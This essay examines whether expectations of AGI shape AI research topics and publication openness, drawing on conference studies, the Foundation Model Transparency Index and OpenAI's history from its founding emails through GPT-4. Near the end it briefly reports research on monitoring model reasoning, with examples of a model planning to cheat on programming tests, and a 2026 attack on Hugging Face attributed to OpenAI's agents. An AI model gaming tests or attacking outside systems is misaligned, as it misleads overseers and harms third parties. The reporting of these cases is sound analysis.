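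The largest category is also one of the most commercially useful. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Someone who expects AGI within a few years would presumably care a lot about how to control an AI that can't be trusted, but the three labs had published nothing on that topic.

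The labs may have worked on the topic more than their papers show. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may hold back safety research because it would help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or because writing a paper takes time. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, which may partly explain why there is so much of it. The count ends in July 2024, and the mix may have changed since.

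Strauss and colleagues, who define safety more broadly, found that companies' published research was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release, while work on bias had declined. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 6% of the university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own products. That is plausible, but researchers who expect AGI soon might well work on alignment instead of on bias in today's chatbots, which could produce much the same pattern.

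No study seems to have tested whether labs whose leaders expect AGI soon publish more safety research. In the data Strauss and colleagues collected, safety made up about 15% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The company figure combines Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft and Meta, so it doesn't separate companies by what their leaders expect.

ETO's ranking of companies by safety articles from 2019 to 2024 is weak evidence that expectations don't matter much, because raw counts favour large companies and ETO's broad definition favours those with many kinds of products. Google comes first with 363, followed by Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, has 93, while OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish few papers of any kind. Strauss and colleagues found none by Anthropic in OpenAlex,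 a large open database of research, because the company posts its work on its own website.

The share of a lab's output that concerns safety would be a better measure. Finke estimated this share in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* by having a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind, and fallen at Anthropic. The fall would be surprising if short timelines led labs to publish more on safety, because Anthropic's leaders have kept predicting very rapid progress. But a reader pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear.

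Another reader pointed out a more serious problem. Frontier labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models. Suppose a lab produces 30 safety papers and 70 capabilities papers a year. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 30% of its output. If it withholds 50 of the capabilities papers, the share doubles to 60%, though nobody has changed what they work on. The safety share of published work therefore can't show what a lab's researchers chose to study unless one also knows what the lab withheld.

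### Is AGI the field's goal?

People can also pursue AGI as a goal without expecting it to arrive at any particular time. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up this goal, mainly because the word hides disagreement about what is worth building. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

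They also think that a vague goal leads to bad science, because almost any good test result can count as progress towards AGI if nobody has said what would count against it. Calling a system general lets its developers put off deciding what it is for, and therefore how to test it. They argue that pursuing AGI means treating value judgements as technical ones, and that the goal spreads because of money and prestige as well as merit. It also favours organisations with the most computing power over other disciplines and the communities that AI affects.

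Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals by many methods. They cite the decades in which the field neglected deep learning as a warning about dropping ideas too early. Klinger and colleagues had the same worry about the methods that deep learning displaced, but acknowledged that some diversity may only reflect researchers' inertia or lack of skills and equipment.

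There is fairly little evidence that AGI now guides the field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite company documents and statements by prominent researchers, but don't count papers or survey researchers. These sources show that influential people have AGI as a goal, but not how many others choose projects because of it. The AAAI survey suggests otherwise, since most respondents did not give top priority to pursuing AGI directly. The fastest-growing topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight include reasoning and language models that also handle images. Someone pursuing AGI might work on either, but both also have obvious commercial uses. Searching papers for the term "AGI" wouldn't help much, because an author may study reasoning as a step towards AGI without saying so, or mention AGI mainly to make routine work sound important.

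Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that the field needs a better definition of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this reply, and their main example is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and grades systems much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Defenders also value a single large aim that can unify a scattered field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems they describe. They still reject the goal because they think having a single goal conflicts with having many goals, and because the term attracts too much hype.

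A precise definition of AGI would answer the complaints about vagueness and untestable claims. It would do less about the concentration of resources, since the largest companies would still have the most computing power. Giving up AGI as a goal might not make research more varied. The companies in the study by Klinger's team researched a narrow range of topics partly because they worked on advertising and recommendation, which they would have had reason to do anyway.

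### Papers don't record expectations

A paper on reasoning in language models could come from someone who expects AGI in three years, from a sceptic who wants to expose the models' limits, or from a student whose supervisor had a grant for that topic. Most papers also have several authors, who may disagree about AGI. So none of these counts can show whether researchers who expect AGI soon choose different topics from their colleagues.

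Topic models could help show whether researchers' expectations about AGI predict what they work on, if someone matched survey answers to publication records. AI Impacts collected forecasts in 2022, before language models came to dominate AI conferences. If it can still match names to answers, it could check whether respondents with short timelines moved to language models or safety earlier than others with the same kind of employer and previous topic.

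## How much AI research is published and how much detail it gives

The main AI conferences publish about ten times as many papers as in 2014, and most of those papers now include code. Companies, however, reveal less than they used to about how they make their most capable models, although several still offer open weights. Whether AI research has become more secretive therefore depends on whether one means the number of papers, the sharing of code and data, the detail developers give about how they built their models, or the availability of weights. The studies that track these changes measure only publication practices, and none of them asked researchers or companies when they expect AGI.

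### Papers and code at five conferences

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest study of conference papers. It covers all 56,800 papers from the main programmes of five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text of each paper and answered a fixed set of questions. The questions were whether any author worked at a company, whether the paper was empirical or theoretical, and whether it documented seven things that help others repeat the research: code, public datasets, the split between training and test data, an outline of the algorithm, hardware, software versions and experimental settings.

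The team refined its questions on 400 papers that one of its members and a colleague had labelled by hand for an earlier study. It then labelled another 160 random papers and compared the model's answers with these labels. The model was right about company authorship in 96% of the papers and about code in 93%. That is accurate enough to show large trends, but small differences between groups could be due to the model's errors.

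The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of empirical papers with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both code and public data from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but this estimate is much less reliable than the figures for code and data because it is based on an earlier study that tried to reproduce only 22 papers of the relevant kinds.

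New conference rules don't seem to explain the change. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the other conferences later adopted checklists or guidelines. Coakley and colleagues compared the trend in each of the seven items at each conference before and after its new rules. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper. Authors had already been sharing more for several years, probably because expectations in the field had changed.

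The share of empirical papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined notably since. Coakley and colleagues also describe this as a fall in the number of company papers, but their chart shows percentages. The conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and nearly twice as many in 2024, so the company share would have to be about 45% lower than in 2021 before the number of company papers fell below its 2021 level. Companies may therefore be publishing more conference papers than ever.

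Withholding is one possible reason for the smaller share. Universities may also have increased their output faster than companies did. And because a single company author is enough for a paper to count, the share would fall if companies took part in fewer joint projects with universities, even if they published all their own work. (The fall in industry-funded papers is a separate matter, since companies also pay for research by academics.)

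The papers that companies still publish have become better documented relative to academic ones. Coakley and colleagues compared how often each group documented each of the seven items, by conference and year. Academic papers usually led until 2017, and company papers have more often led since 2018. The team suggests that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, by people with academic backgrounds who follow academic standards. Companies may also be willing to release the code for these papers because it no longer gives them an advantage.

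If this is right, the improvement could come from companies withholding more. Suppose a company publishes all 100 papers it writes and releases the code for 60 of them. If it then withholds 30 of the other 40, 60 of the 70 papers it publishes come with code. Its rate of code sharing rises from 60% to 86%, although it has become less open.

The suggestion is plausible but untested, because nobody outside the companies can compare the papers they stopped submitting with the ones they kept submitting. The improvement it is meant to explain is modest. Company papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that chance could produce. Those totals include the early years when academics led, so companies may still have had a real lead since 2018. But in 2024 academic papers were still ahead on code at all five conferences, while company papers were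 ahead at all five on describing how they had split their data, which reveals far less to a rival than code does.

An older study, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap in code sharing. It took a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 of which presented a new model. Code was available for 69 of those 94 (73%). Papers with a higher proportion of company authors shared code less often, after adjusting for the year and the number of authors. Among all-academic teams, 81% released their code, compared with an estimate of about 49% for all-company teams.

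That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 94 papers. If we treat the academic figure as exact, the true figure for company teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 80%. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked only at papers with new models, where the code is probably worth more, and separated papers written wholly at companies from those with one company author among many. These choices may explain why the gap is larger than at the five conferences. Their analysis stops at 2021, so if the gap is real, companies were already more reluctant than academic teams to share code before ChatGPT existed.

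### What developers disclose about their models

Conference papers reveal little about the most capable models, because companies usually describe those in their own reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, tries to measure what developers disclose about such models. It rates each company's flagship model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and how the method has changed.

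| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public information collected by the index team | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports by the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports by seven companies; the index team compiled the other six | 41 |

Much of the sharp rise and subsequent sharp fall in these averages comes from the method. In 2024 the companies could earn points by including new information in their reports to the index team, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team added topics and made several indicators harder to satisfy.

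The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the four newcomers low scores: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop in the average score.

Participation also fell. In 2025, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting. Declining to take part is still a choice about disclosure, but the reason could be a shortage of staff time or a wish for secrecy.

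Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025), and falls that large are hard to dismiss. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five, though the stricter indicators could explain the falls at Google and Anthropic. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a clearer example of a company disclosing less. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, and in 2025 it did not. Scores rose for Writer and IBM, and IBM's 95 is the highest in any edition.

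A company's total score is a poor guide to how much research it publishes. Only three of the 2025 indicators concern training methods and code, and another four concern the model itself, including its size and architecture. Each of these counts the same as disclosing a reward scheme for people who find security flaws, or the amount of water used in training, so a company could publish its training method in full and still score badly. The model indicators are more informative about published research, and Stanford CRFM found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on them.

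Open weights and technical detail have followed different trends. Three of the 10 developers in the first edition had flagship models with open weights, compared with five of the 13 in 2025, though the two lists include different companies. The five averaged 50 points in 2025, and the other eight averaged about 35. Most of that lead comes from IBM. The other four open-weight developers averaged 39, and three of the best known (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) scored between 26 and 32. A company that releases weights without explaining how it trained them reverses the priorities of researchers in the 2019 survey by Zhang's team, who felt a much stronger duty to describe their methods than to share the trained model.

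The annual AI Index, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives more direct evidence on technical detail because it looks at individual models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies now make over 90% of notable models, and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. AI publications and open-source development continued to grow. According to a Fudan University summary of the report, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 lacked training code and only four were fully open source. These counts cover only one year, so they don't show how fast disclosure has fallen.

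Some of the decline may have happened without any developer changing its habits. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, among models in the top quarter for computing power at release, academic labs built around 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. If companies have always disclosed less than universities, the average large model would come with less detail because a company is now more likely to have made it.

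### What the counts miss

Counts of all AI papers, like counts of safety papers, leave out the work that companies withhold. A lab that gets 200 results and publishes 100 looks the same as one that gets 100 and publishes them all. The share of results withheld would be the most useful figure to compare with expectations about AGI, but only the labs can calculate it.

Gaps in a database can also look like a decline in publishing. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, used the OpenAlex catalogue to count papers by leading AI companies. They found less data for 2022, and to a lesser extent 2021, because Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the catalogue's main sources, had stopped adding new entries in May 2021. A chart based on those records would show company papers falling from about the time that company involvement in conferences actually began to decline. The June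 2026 study avoids this problem because it took its papers from the conferences' own proceedings and archives.

Some companies are also harder to find in such a catalogue. OpenAlex had linked 81 works to OpenAI, but a search for the company's name in authors' listed affiliations returned 236. The entry for the GPT-3 paper, one of OpenAI's best-known publications, did not mention the company. Cottier and colleagues corrected the records by hand and ended up with 163 OpenAI works, about twice as many as OpenAlex had linked to the company.

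Much of what frontier labs publish, such as blog posts and system cards, isn't in papers, so conference counts leave it out. The June 2026 study also excludes journals, workshops and the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. If a company moves its results from NeurIPS to its own website, its conference count falls even though the results are still public. The website version may give less detail and go through no outside review, so the move would often reduce openness, but by less than the count suggests.

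Coakley and colleagues recorded whether a paper mentioned a link to code but did not check that the link worked or that the code was complete, so some papers counted as open may not be. Public records may also understate what companies disclose, because a company can give information to governments or safety institutes without making it public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, argues that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour this private disclosure. A company might therefore tell regulators more each year while publishing less.

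### Before and after ChatGPT

A common explanation for AI secrecy is that companies stopped publishing once ChatGPT showed how much money language models could make. The dates below allow a rough test of this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Between 2018 and 2021 | The share of conference papers with a company author peaks |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys | The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moves 13 years earlier |
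| Between May 2024 and December 2025 | The average Transparency Index score falls from 58 to 41, partly because the method changed |

Companies' share of conference papers peaked in 2021 at the latest, so ChatGPT, which came out at the end of 2022, can't have started the decline. Conferences collect papers months before they meet, so 2023 was the first year ChatGPT could have affected. The decline could have started because of earlier commercial caution or simply because academic research was growing rapidly.

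ChatGPT may still have made the decline steeper. Coakley and colleagues tested the effect of checklists by comparing trends before and after each conference introduced one. They have made their data public, so someone could use the same method to compare how fast the company share fell before 2023 and afterwards. But the data include only two years of conferences after ChatGPT, so a change in slope could easily be noise.

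The Transparency Index is less useful for this purpose because it has no score from before ChatGPT; its first edition appeared 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The index recorded a fall in 2025, but that was three years after the release, and many other things had changed by then, including the index itself and some labs' publication rules.

Researchers in general don't seem to have expected AGI sooner when companies' share of conference papers began to fall, which is also evidence against the idea that ordinary researchers' shorter AGI timelines caused the decline. The large change in the AI Impacts forecasts came after the 2022 survey. Among the 49 people who gave forecasts in both 2016 and 2019, the combined date moved later, if it moved at all.

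Company leaders may have shortened their AGI forecasts earlier than the people in these surveys. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, two years before ChatGPT and before he worked at OpenAI. If executives at a few labs revised their forecasts similarly at that time, that could have led them to start restricting publication. No survey recorded executives' forecasts year by year, so the timing neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

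Competition and expectations about AGI become very hard to separate as explanations after November 2022, because ChatGPT gave companies a valuable product to compete over and gave researchers a reason to expect AGI sooner. In yearly data, competition and short timelines would both go from low to high between 2022 and 2023. A statistical model would then fit the data equally well whether it attributed any later fall in openness to competition, to expectations, or to any mixture of the two.

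More years of data would help separate the effects of AGI timelines and commercial competition only if the two stopped changing together, for example if timelines lengthened while companies competed as hard as ever. Comparing organisations within the same year would be quicker. The most useful cases would be an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon but have nothing to sell, and a company that faces strong rivals but whose leaders doubt that AGI is close.

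## OpenAI's statements about AGI and its publishing since 2015

In OpenAI's first years, its leaders thought AGI might come soon, and it had nothing to sell. It then took on investors, launched products and gained rivals, and in 2023 it declined to explain how it had trained its best model. Many of its leaders' early emails became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company, so there are dated records of both what the leaders said they expected and what OpenAI published.

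One explanation of this history is that OpenAI's leaders always expected to publish less as AGI came closer, and then did so. The other is that OpenAI became secretive once it had investors and products to protect, and used its early statements to justify the secrecy.

### Plans to withhold research before the launch

OpenAI (2015) announced at its launch on 11 December 2015 that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It gave no date for human-level AI, saying the timing was hard to predict because of AI's surprising history.

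The founders had already discussed exceptions in private. In June, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that they would have an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In October he proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reports. Three weeks before the launch, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

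The founding announcement mentions none of this. Musk had told Altman that the announcement's "whole point" was to attract top talent, and a promise to publish would have appealed to the academics they wanted to hire.

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a complaint about OpenAI's enthusiasm for open source. The Verge says the complaint came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It linked to a blog post about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that people have little time to react. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

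Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) published the email in response to Musk's lawsuit, the main text of its post replaced that clause with an ellipsis. The clause matters because an organisation that shares its research to attract staff can stop once it has them, whatever it believes about AGI. The email is good evidence that Sutskever expected safety to require secrecy, and equally good evidence that OpenAI's openness was partly a hiring strategy.

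Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, gave a similar account in March 2016 when a fact checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In his draft answer, he wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. On an early mission page, OpenAI went further and promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", although it expected to create formal processes for keeping some things private. The page mentions 60 researchers and engineers, which suggests it dates from the second half of 2017.

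The emails therefore show that OpenAI's leaders already expected to withhold some work before the organization had any investors. They had considered commercial options just as early, though. When Altman described the planned bylaws, Musk replied that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In May 2016 Brockman wrote that OpenAI had no problem with other people keeping AI proprietary and might "even generate revenue" itself one day.

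### Money, rivals and the 2018 Charter

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders expected AGI fairly soon. In July, Sutskever wrote to Musk that in as little as four years computers would be fast enough for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He wrote that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which puts the earliest plausible date at roughly 2023 to 2025. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years.

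Both statements were also arguments for money. Sutskever was asking to expand OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and Brockman was reporting on conversations with potential donors and investors. In its own history of the period, OpenAI says it learned from its research in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power.

Sutskever and Brockman's exchange with Musk in September 2017 is better evidence that they meant what they said about AGI. They told Musk, their most important donor, that his proposed for-profit company could let him become a dictator through AGI. He replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. If they had thought AGI was only a fundraising story, they would have had little reason to risk losing his funding, though they were also negotiating over their own shares.

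The leaders also heard a commercial argument for secrecy in this period. In July 2017 Sutskever reported, apparently with pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, argued that OpenAI lacked the money to compete with Google. He said that by doing its research openly, OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Musk called Karpathy "exactly right" and forwarded his email to Brockman and Sutskever.

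That same day Brockman had written to Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", though just over two years earlier OpenAI had promised to strongly encourage it. He did not mention danger or rivals as a reason. He may have been exaggerating, because he was responding to a chart of submissions to a leading conference, which Google dominated with 83, and so had reason to say that OpenAI wasn't trying to compete on papers. He still wanted OpenAI to keep other organisations "honest and open" by example.

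On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's Charter, which OpenAI published on 9 April. OpenAI wrote, in the same words in both versions, that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future, and that it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In the published Charter, it also wrote that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, included the Charter in testimony to Congress later that month and described it as governing how the organisation approaches its mission (Clark 2018).

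The Charter is weaker evidence for the expectations explanation than the emails of 2015 and 2016, because OpenAI was already planning to take investors' money when it wrote the Charter. A court filing by Musk quotes notes from November 2017 in which Brockman concluded that "we truly want" the for-profit company. OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* that the filing omitted much of the context, but by both accounts the founders had discussed a for-profit for months before the Charter. When OpenAI's leaders wrote the earlier emails, the company had little commercial reason for secrecy.

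The Charter also does not give competition as a reason to publish less, although Karpathy had made that argument to Brockman and Sutskever two months earlier. They may have disagreed with him or thought the argument would look bad in a statement of principles.

On 23 April 2018, two weeks after the Charter was published, Zilis reported that rapid progress by OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 had made people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. That year OpenAI also deleted a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from its mission statement, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Either shorter timelines or the search for investors could explain the deletion.

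### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's decisions about how much to publish on its language models' training have not followed the same pattern as its decisions about whether to release their weights.

| Model | What OpenAI published about how it made the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Size, design and an outline of the data, but not the dataset or training code | Released in stages between February and November |
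| GPT-3, 2020 | Size, design, training settings and the mix of data sources | Not released |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Almost nothing about size, data or training method | Not released |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Size and design, with only a general account of the data | Released |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing and said that its decision might be an early example of this. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

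GPT-2 is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what the Charter had predicted, and for the stated reason. But OpenAI mostly withheld a model rather than research, since the accompanying paper gave the model's size and design. OpenAI also feared harm from fake text, which someone with no view on AGI could worry about just as much.

Commercial motives alone don't explain OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 well. OpenAI had no product based on the model when it withheld the full version. It later released that version, even though by then it had announced its for-profit company, a month after the withholding, and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Some critics thought the initial caution was a publicity stunt, which would be a different commercial motive.

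*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper that Tom Brown and colleagues published in May 2020, is a problem for both explanations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The paper listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight versions of the model. It also gave the share of training text from each source, although it didn't identify two collections of books. An experienced team with enough computing power could learn a lot from it. Meta later built a model of the same size to roughly match GPT-3.

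OpenAI published more detail about GPT-3 than about GPT-2, although GPT-3 was far more capable. This is the opposite of what its leaders should have done if they meant to publish less as AGI approached. The Charter gave no date, so they could have thought that the dangerous stage was still years away. But that explanation makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, because any decision to publish or withhold details could be explained by how close they thought that stage was.

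The paper is also evidence against the idea that investors alone made OpenAI secretive, because it came out 14 months after the for-profit company was created and ten months after Microsoft's first investment. OpenAI did not yet have a popular product or close rivals in selling language models. It began offering paid access to GPT-3 two weeks after the paper, so a detailed account of the model's abilities was also good advertising. This is consistent with a narrower commercial explanation, that OpenAI published while it gained more from the attention than its competitors gained from the details.

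OpenAI published the paper but kept the model's weights, sold access to the model, and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence in September 2020. When Musk complained publicly that this seemed like the opposite of open, Altman texted him that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that OpenAI could still offer everyone access to the model. The text is now a trial exhibit. By then OpenAI's leaders apparently used "open" to mean access to a service rather than to the research.

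OpenAI kept publishing detailed papers for almost two more years. In March 2022 it explained how it had used people's ratings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better and was already on sale. It released ChatGPT that November with only a blog post. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

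Sutskever told The Verge's James Vincent that week that safety was not yet as pressing a reason for secrecy as competition, but that it would become one. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He didn't describe the change as planned, although his 2016 email had called the openness temporary. His ranking of the reasons is strong evidence for the commercial explanation of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, because he had made the safety argument himself in 2016 and had little to gain by playing it down.

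### How well the dates fit each explanation

OpenAI largely stopped publishing its training methods between March 2022 and March 2023. That was about seven years after Sutskever's email, five after the Charter and four after the launch of the for-profit company. All three came too early to explain the timing by themselves.

The popularity of ChatGPT fits the timing much better. OpenAI now had a product that millions of people used, and larger companies were rushing to copy it. Pressure from Microsoft had also grown. In 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to colleagues that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the following year, and called for a new agreement that would give it OpenAI's "know-how", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Early in 2023 he urged Altman to start selling ChatGPT subscriptions soon. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor,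 was therefore asking for knowledge of how the models worked, in return for money, in the same period that OpenAI stopped sharing it with the public.

Expectations about AGI also partly fit the timing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published less than three weeks before the GPT-4 report, Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious about creating and deploying its models as they got closer to AGI. He was writing about models in use rather than papers. But if OpenAI's leaders thought GPT-4 was a large step towards AGI, Sutskever's original argument should also have started to matter in 2023.

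Knowing when OpenAI decided what to leave out of the GPT-4 report could help explain why it did so. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. If its staff made the decision during those months, ChatGPT's success can't have been the cause, though they would still have had commercial reasons because OpenAI was already selling GPT-3. If they decided in early 2023, the commercial explanation would look stronger.

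OpenAI's leaders correctly predicted that they would publish less, but they apparently did not predict the reason. In early statements, OpenAI said it expected to keep some research secret for safety, and on its mission page it promised not to do so for private benefit. The GPT-4 report gave competition as a reason for withholding details, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

OpenAI's leaders could answer that competing serves the mission. According to the Charter, OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, and Altman made the same case for taking Microsoft's money in his message to Musk. If they sincerely believed this, their expectation of AGI was part of why they competed, and so indirectly part of why they kept secrets. This position is coherent, but it would justify withholding anything that helps OpenAI stay ahead, whether or not the information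 is dangerous. What OpenAI withheld also doesn't show whether it acted for this reason or for ordinary business reasons.

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly who received them. That would be useful to know, because a company worried mainly about danger should be more willing to share such details with safety researchers than with commercial partners.

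### What the lawsuit added

Musk complained in his 2024 lawsuit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). His 2016 reply of "Yup" to Sutskever's email weakens the complaint, because it shows that he accepted the principle of sharing less. But Sutskever gave only the safety argument in that email, so the reply doesn't show that Musk accepted commercial reasons for sharing less.

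On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so OpenAI's victory isn't evidence that its secrecy was consistent with its founding promises.

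The content of those promises is partly in dispute. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer said that the founding charter required OpenAI to open-source its technology, and that its leaders had failed to do so while Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The articles of incorporation quoted in The Verge's list, which dates them to December 2015, promise only to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which would have given OpenAI a lot of discretion over when to do so. The Verge may be quoting a later version, because the text also has the Charter's phrase about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which the founding announcement did not use.

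The trial record is also selective, because lawyers on both sides chose exhibits that helped them argue about control, donations and profit. They had much less reason to look for discussions of individual papers. The exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026 include no message about what to leave out of the GPT-4 report, which is the decision that matters most here.

### What OpenAI publishes now

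OpenAI has since become more open in some respects. In August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Their documentation gives their size and design but describes the training data only in general terms. Before the release, OpenAI tried to train the larger model to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, and it published the results. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed.

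OpenAI also publishes many safety findings. The GPT-4 report included a long system card covering testing by outside experts, and later models have come with system cards too. The company now has an alignment blog. *Hello World*, its first post, describes the blog as a place for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including early ideas and narrow results.

This matches OpenAI's prediction in its 2018 Charter that it would do less traditional publishing and share more safety research. But a company that cared only about competition would probably do much the same. Test results for dangerous behaviour rarely help a rival build a better model, and they reassure customers and governments. A company can also leave out findings that make it look bad, and readers of a system card can't check whether it has.

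When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it had both commercial and safety reasons for not showing users the model's full reasoning. It cited "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025 it published research on that kind of monitoring, with examples of a model planning in its reasoning to cheat on programming tests. Outsiders learned about a safety problem without getting the reasoning traces that a competitor could have used for training.

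Incidents are a harder test because they are embarrassing. In August 2026 OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the July attack by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the same day. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. But OpenAI could have said much less about its own part, and letting outside organisations investigate gave it less control over the account.

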